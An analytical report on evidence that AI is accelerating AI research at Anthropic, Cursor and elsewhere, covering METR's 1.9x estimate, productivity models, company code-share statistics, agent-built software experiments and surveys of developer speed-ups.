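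METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

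The 1.9x figure depends heavily on METR's method of analysis, and other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4x, for which METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, in which case 1.9x is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores a poor guide to Anthropic's pace. METR also warned that progress on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to less defined work.

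Including unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x, as the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. With public models alone, one could still argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace. Outsiders who follow only released products would therefore have had trouble seeing the acceleration.

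Anthropic was more modest in its public report in August, saying that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, noted that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below a doubling and thought this more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the pace had more than doubled. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

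### How much of the acceleration came from AI

A lab can speed up for reasons other than AI assistance, such as hiring or a lucky discovery. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. But it had no decisive evidence on AI's share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR also thought other factors had probably contributed to the gains in late 2025.

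Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that material had been redacted and how much its conclusions depended on that material.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI did double the pace, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about AI's contribution. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

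Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

$$\text{pace of algorithmic progress} \propto L^{0.5} \cdot C^{0.5}$$

where $L$ is labour and $C$ is compute for experiments. If $C$ stays on its old trend, doubling the pace takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10x, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. That is far above the 2x for coding that Kokotajlo used in the summer, and it covers everything researchers do.

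Informal polls of Anthropic's staff gave figures as high as 12x, and Cotra finds the match surprisingly good. METR gave the polls little weight because staff had answered without much thought. METR's first trial had also shown that programmers can badly misjudge their own speed, so the match is weak evidence.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption about $C$. When AI makes researchers faster, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. METR is confident about training compute, but experiments use a separate share of a company's chips. Tadepalli calculates that such an increase in chips for experiments would bring AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

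Tadepalli's version of the formula, which gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45, illustrates the effect. For algorithms to improve three times as fast as before, researchers must be about 7.4 times as productive if compute for experiments stays on trend, but only 4.2 times as productive if compute is double the trend. Whether to credit AI with the extra compute is partly a matter of definition, since on this account the company bought the chips because AI had made them more useful. But the lower figure is the relevant one for estimating how much AI speeds up people.

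### Bottlenecks and the forecasts

The case against a fast take-off rests largely on bottlenecks, such as a shortage of chips or good ideas. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz adds that METR also saw no strong diminishing returns. But Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis, so outsiders can't tell which bottlenecks METR considered or how closely it looked at each.

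People also still do essential parts of the work. METR found that AI alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that it might soon. Cotra's point about easy discoveries also applies here. The number of human researchers is growing at about its old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising just to hold progress at twice its former pace.

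Within a week, the assessment had changed the AI 2027 team's forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's estimates imply AI is speeding up AI progress by 1.7x, five months ahead of the original scenario. They all now expect that, barring a deliberate slowdown, AI will reach the point in 2027 where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the update, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

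Much of this revision depends on the 80% guess. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, its contribution is $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.7x. If Tadepalli is right that the share is below half, AI's contribution is less than $2^{0.5}$, or about 1.4x.

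## What companies and programmers say about AI-written code

Anthropic let METR study its research from the inside. For most companies, outsiders have only what executives choose to report, which is most often the percentage of the company's new code that AI wrote.

### The forecast of 90%

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He did not specify whose code he meant or how to count it, and companies have since counted in different ways.

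Google's figures come from its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor* (Buntz, 2026) reports the figures for Cursor and its customers, which Jordan Topoleski, Cursor's chief operating officer, gave at an event in April 2026. Anthropic published its May 2026 figure in *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic's September figure comes from the filing for its stock-market listing, as reported in LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026).

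| Date | Whose code | AI's share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Google | over 25% | new code that AI generated and engineers accepted |
| April 2025 | Google | over 30% | the same |
| Autumn 2025 | Google | about 50% | the same |
| April 2026 | Google | 75% | the same |
| Early 2026 | Cursor | 70–75% | code that originated with AI |
| April 2026 | Cursor's average large customer | over 60% | code released to users |
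| May 2026 | Anthropic | over 80% | lines merged into production that it can trace to Claude |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | over 90% | contributions to its codebase |

The share of code written by AI rose steeply, as Amodei predicted, but later than he expected. His deadline passed in September 2025. By then, Anthropic's leaders had begun to say that Claude wrote 90% or more of the company's code, but that estimate included scripts and experimental code. Claude's share of lines merged into production, a stricter measure, was still somewhere above 80% in May 2026. The September 2026 figure came a year after the deadline, from a company that makes a coding agent. The share at Cursor's average large customer was only about 6% in spring 2025.

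The amount of code has grown even faster than AI's share of it. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), citing an amended version of the filing, puts the third-quarter figure at more than 45 times. If both figures count the same thing, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter. Productivity is unlikely to have risen that much so quickly, and Anthropic had already called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

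The share doesn't show how much people still write, either. If 20% of the code in the second quarter did not come from Claude, that remainder was 1.6 times all the code the typical engineer merged in 2024. It was that large because it includes files that other software generated and lines by Claude that Anthropic's tracking missed, not because engineers were typing 60% more by hand.

### Who leads the research work

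In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a set of metrics, including an estimate of the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads. The estimate for August was about 26%, up from under 1% in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic concluded that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated it on a six-level scale proposed by Epoch AI. "Leading" is the second-highest level, at which AI does most of a task from a general instruction and a person only supervises.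 No task reached the top level, at which AI works entirely alone. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI.

This measure covers more than coding, so it is more relevant to automated research than a count of lines of code. But Claude rated its own contribution, and a rating of who led a task doesn't show how long the task would have taken without AI. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators check such figures.

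### Cursor's agents at work

On 14 January 2026 Cursor described an experiment in running coding agents for weeks at a time. The experiment's best-known product was FastRender, a web browser that hundreds of agents built in parallel. Topoleski said the agents wrote about 1.3 million lines of code in six days, and the browser had many bugs but could load Google's home page. In a demonstration it also displayed Wikipedia and CNN, with black boxes in place of some pictures.

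Cursor said the agents had built the browser, FastRender, from scratch, but the code used Mozilla's Servo browser engine and an existing page-layout library. Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain Servo, called the result "a tangle of spaghetti" whose design could never support a real browser engine. Terzian wanted people to set the design and agents to add features that follow it, and did not object to using AI for such a project. Software Improvement Group, a firm that assesses code, gave FastRender 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, placing it in the bottom 5% of the systems the firm compares.

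The same firm estimated that the code represented roughly 110 years of work for one programmer. Dividing that by the few weeks the project took would give a speed-up of more than a thousandfold. But the estimate is based on 3.16 million lines, which Buntz notes include other people's code and the agents' working notes. Writing for Cursor in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin (2026) conceded that the browser "fell far short of polished software".

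Lin's later experiment was better controlled. Cursor redesigned the system so that some agents only plan and divide up the work, and others, usually running on cheaper models, carry it out. It then had the old and new systems rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its documentation alone. Both had the same models and time limit, and Cursor scored them on tests hidden from the agents. With the Grok 4.5 model, the new system passed 80% of the tests after four hours. The old system ran into so much trouble that Cursor paused it before the second hour.

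That result is good evidence that better coordination improved the agents. It provides little evidence about uplift, because no human team attempted the task. SQLite's code is also public, so the models had probably seen it in training. A program can also pass its tests and still be as hard to maintain as FastRender.

Cursor has also put these groups of agents to practical use. They have found and fixed security flaws in open-source software, added tests to Cursor's own code, and generated training data amounting to billions of tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. Generating training data is the closest of these tasks to AI research, since Cursor trains its own models.

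The company made its largest claim about its own product when the name changed in November. Faisal (2026) reported in *Cursor Is Now Grok Build* that, according to the company, a small team of engineers, project managers and designers had used its agents to rewrite the whole application in a few weeks, after expecting the job to take several months. If that means four weeks instead of four months, the team went about four times as fast as planned. But the plan was the company's own guess, and software schedules are often wrong with or without AI. A rewrite also suits agents unusually well, since the old program shows what the new one should do. The most visible change, a new window for managing agents, was still in beta at the time of the announcement, so some of the bug-finding was still to be done.

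### What users report

Surveys can reach far more people than experiments, but they only record what people believe. METR had already found a wide gap between how fast people thought they worked and their measured speed, so it worded its questions carefully when it surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. One question asked how long they would have needed, without AI, to produce work as valuable as what they had delivered in the past month. Another asked how many copies of themselves, all working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

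The median answer was that AI made people's work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. When asked about speed alone, people gave a median of 3x. METR had expected the figure for speed to be higher than the one for value, and gives the example of a researcher who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI does nothing for the rest of the week, the average speed-up is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9x, without the researcher becoming nearly four times as useful.

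METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that they knew about the earlier gap and corrected for it, but they may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their work. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed gains of 10x or more on at least two questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

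Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. Respondents estimated a year afterward that their gain in March 2025 had been 1.3x. Around March 2025, developers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with AI but believed it was speeding them up. The two groups were different people, but their similar beliefs give some reason to doubt the respondents' estimate.

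Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure in a March 2026 poll of 130 people across its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as they would without any AI. The geometric mean, which the AI Futures Project uses, was also 4x. The question covered only the kinds of project people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude examples like the website. Anthropic still expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought hard about the question.

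*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, disputed both the 4x figure and Anthropic's interpretation of it. The post's author would expect powerful AI much sooner if the figure were real. Anthropic had written that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40x. Redwood guessed that about 5x would be enough, in which case a true 4x would already bring Anthropic close to a doubling. People who agreed about the survey could therefore still disagree widely about what it implied for AI research.

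Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025 for dictating requests to Cursor and accepting its edits without reading them, an approach meant for throwaway weekend projects. That October, after writing mostly by hand a small program for training chatbots, he called the excitement about coding agents exaggerated. By late January 2026 he had changed his mind. *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* reports that he went from writing 80% of his code by hand in November to having agents write 80% in December, and that he called this the biggest change in two decades of programming.

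Karpathy's reversal is more persuasive because he had tried agents and been disappointed. It also happened within weeks, too quickly for a slow gain in skill to fully explain it. But he wasn't sure how to measure the speed-up, and thought the main effect might be that he did more, including projects that would not have been worth the effort before.

### Why a share of code is not a speedup

If AI writes 90% of the code, programmers work ten times as fast only if they need the same code as before and spend no time on the AI's part. In practice they have to explain what they want, check the result and fix what is wrong. They also ask for code that they would never have written themselves. Redwood Research guessed in October 2025 that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI lets people produce a lot of very low-value code with little effort.

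Companies' own statements fit this. In June 2025, Pichai estimated that AI had made Google's engineers about 10% faster, at a time when it generated more than 30% of the company's new code. Anthropic's August 2026 report, which stopped short of claiming a doubling, also credited Claude with a "large majority" of merged code, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

Even a real speed-up in coding makes a whole project faster only to the extent that coding took up time in the first place. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If coding takes a fraction $p$ of a project's time and becomes $k$ times faster, while everything else stays the same, the whole project speeds up by

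$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

Suppose coding takes 40% of a research project and AI makes it 10 times faster. A project that took 100 days would then take 64, with 4 for coding and 60 for everything else, making it 1.56 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take 60 days, so the speed-up could never exceed 1.67 times. After the tenfold gain, coding is about 6% of the remaining time, so an even better coding agent would make little difference.

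The work left to people can also grow. Anthropic found that people could not review code as fast as Claude produced it, so review became a bottleneck. Topoleski relayed a similar account from a large insurance company, where weekly output had risen from about 150,000 lines of code to 800,000, and code review and the systems for merging code were breaking down. Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, sees verification becoming the biggest bottleneck in AI-powered software development.

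The formula assumes that people keep doing the same project in the same way. But a researcher who can produce code quickly with AI might build a tool that makes results easier to interpret, or test an idea right away instead of debating it for a week. Faster coding would then save time in the other 60% too, so a research team that reorganizes its work around AI could exceed the 1.67x limit.

### When AI does the rest of the work

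The more serious reply to the bottleneck argument is that AI is now taking on the other 60% too. If AI also makes the rest of the project in the example twice as fast, the total falls from 100 days to 34. The speed-up rises from 1.56x to 2.9x, well above what instant coding alone could achieve.

An AI reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code, and the company calculated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. Research judgement, such as choosing which experiment to run and when to give up on an idea, is harder to automate. To test it, Anthropic took 129 moments from early 2026 at which a researcher working with Claude had gone off course, and had various models propose the next step. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of each session, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's 64% of the time,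 up from 51% for the best model five months before.

Those were moments when people were known to have chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The models were improving but were still far from replacing a good researcher's judgement.

In the summer of 2026 the AI Futures Project reported preliminary findings that were more favourable to AI. They came from P-Zero Research, which was testing models' research taste, the skill of judging which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. On P-Zero's tasks, which have checkable results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts. The findings led Lifland to expect somewhat faster progress in research taste. Another of the project's forecasters also took them as a sign that the automated coder would come sooner, because if AI is closer to human-level taste than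 expected, it is probably closer to human-level coding too.

Better taste in choosing experiments would save computing power as well as people's time, because a lab would need to run fewer of them. If AI's choices let a lab learn twice as much from the same computing power, algorithms would improve about 1.4 times as fast by Cotra's formula, with no extra labour.

To produce that gain, the AI would have to choose clearly better than a lab's own researchers, who are already experts. A lab also has to decide which problems are worth working on, and those decisions are much harder to check than the result of an assigned task. If Claude instantly did all the work in Anthropic's 26% and nothing else got faster, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. A larger gain would require speeding up the other 74%, where people still do more than supervise.
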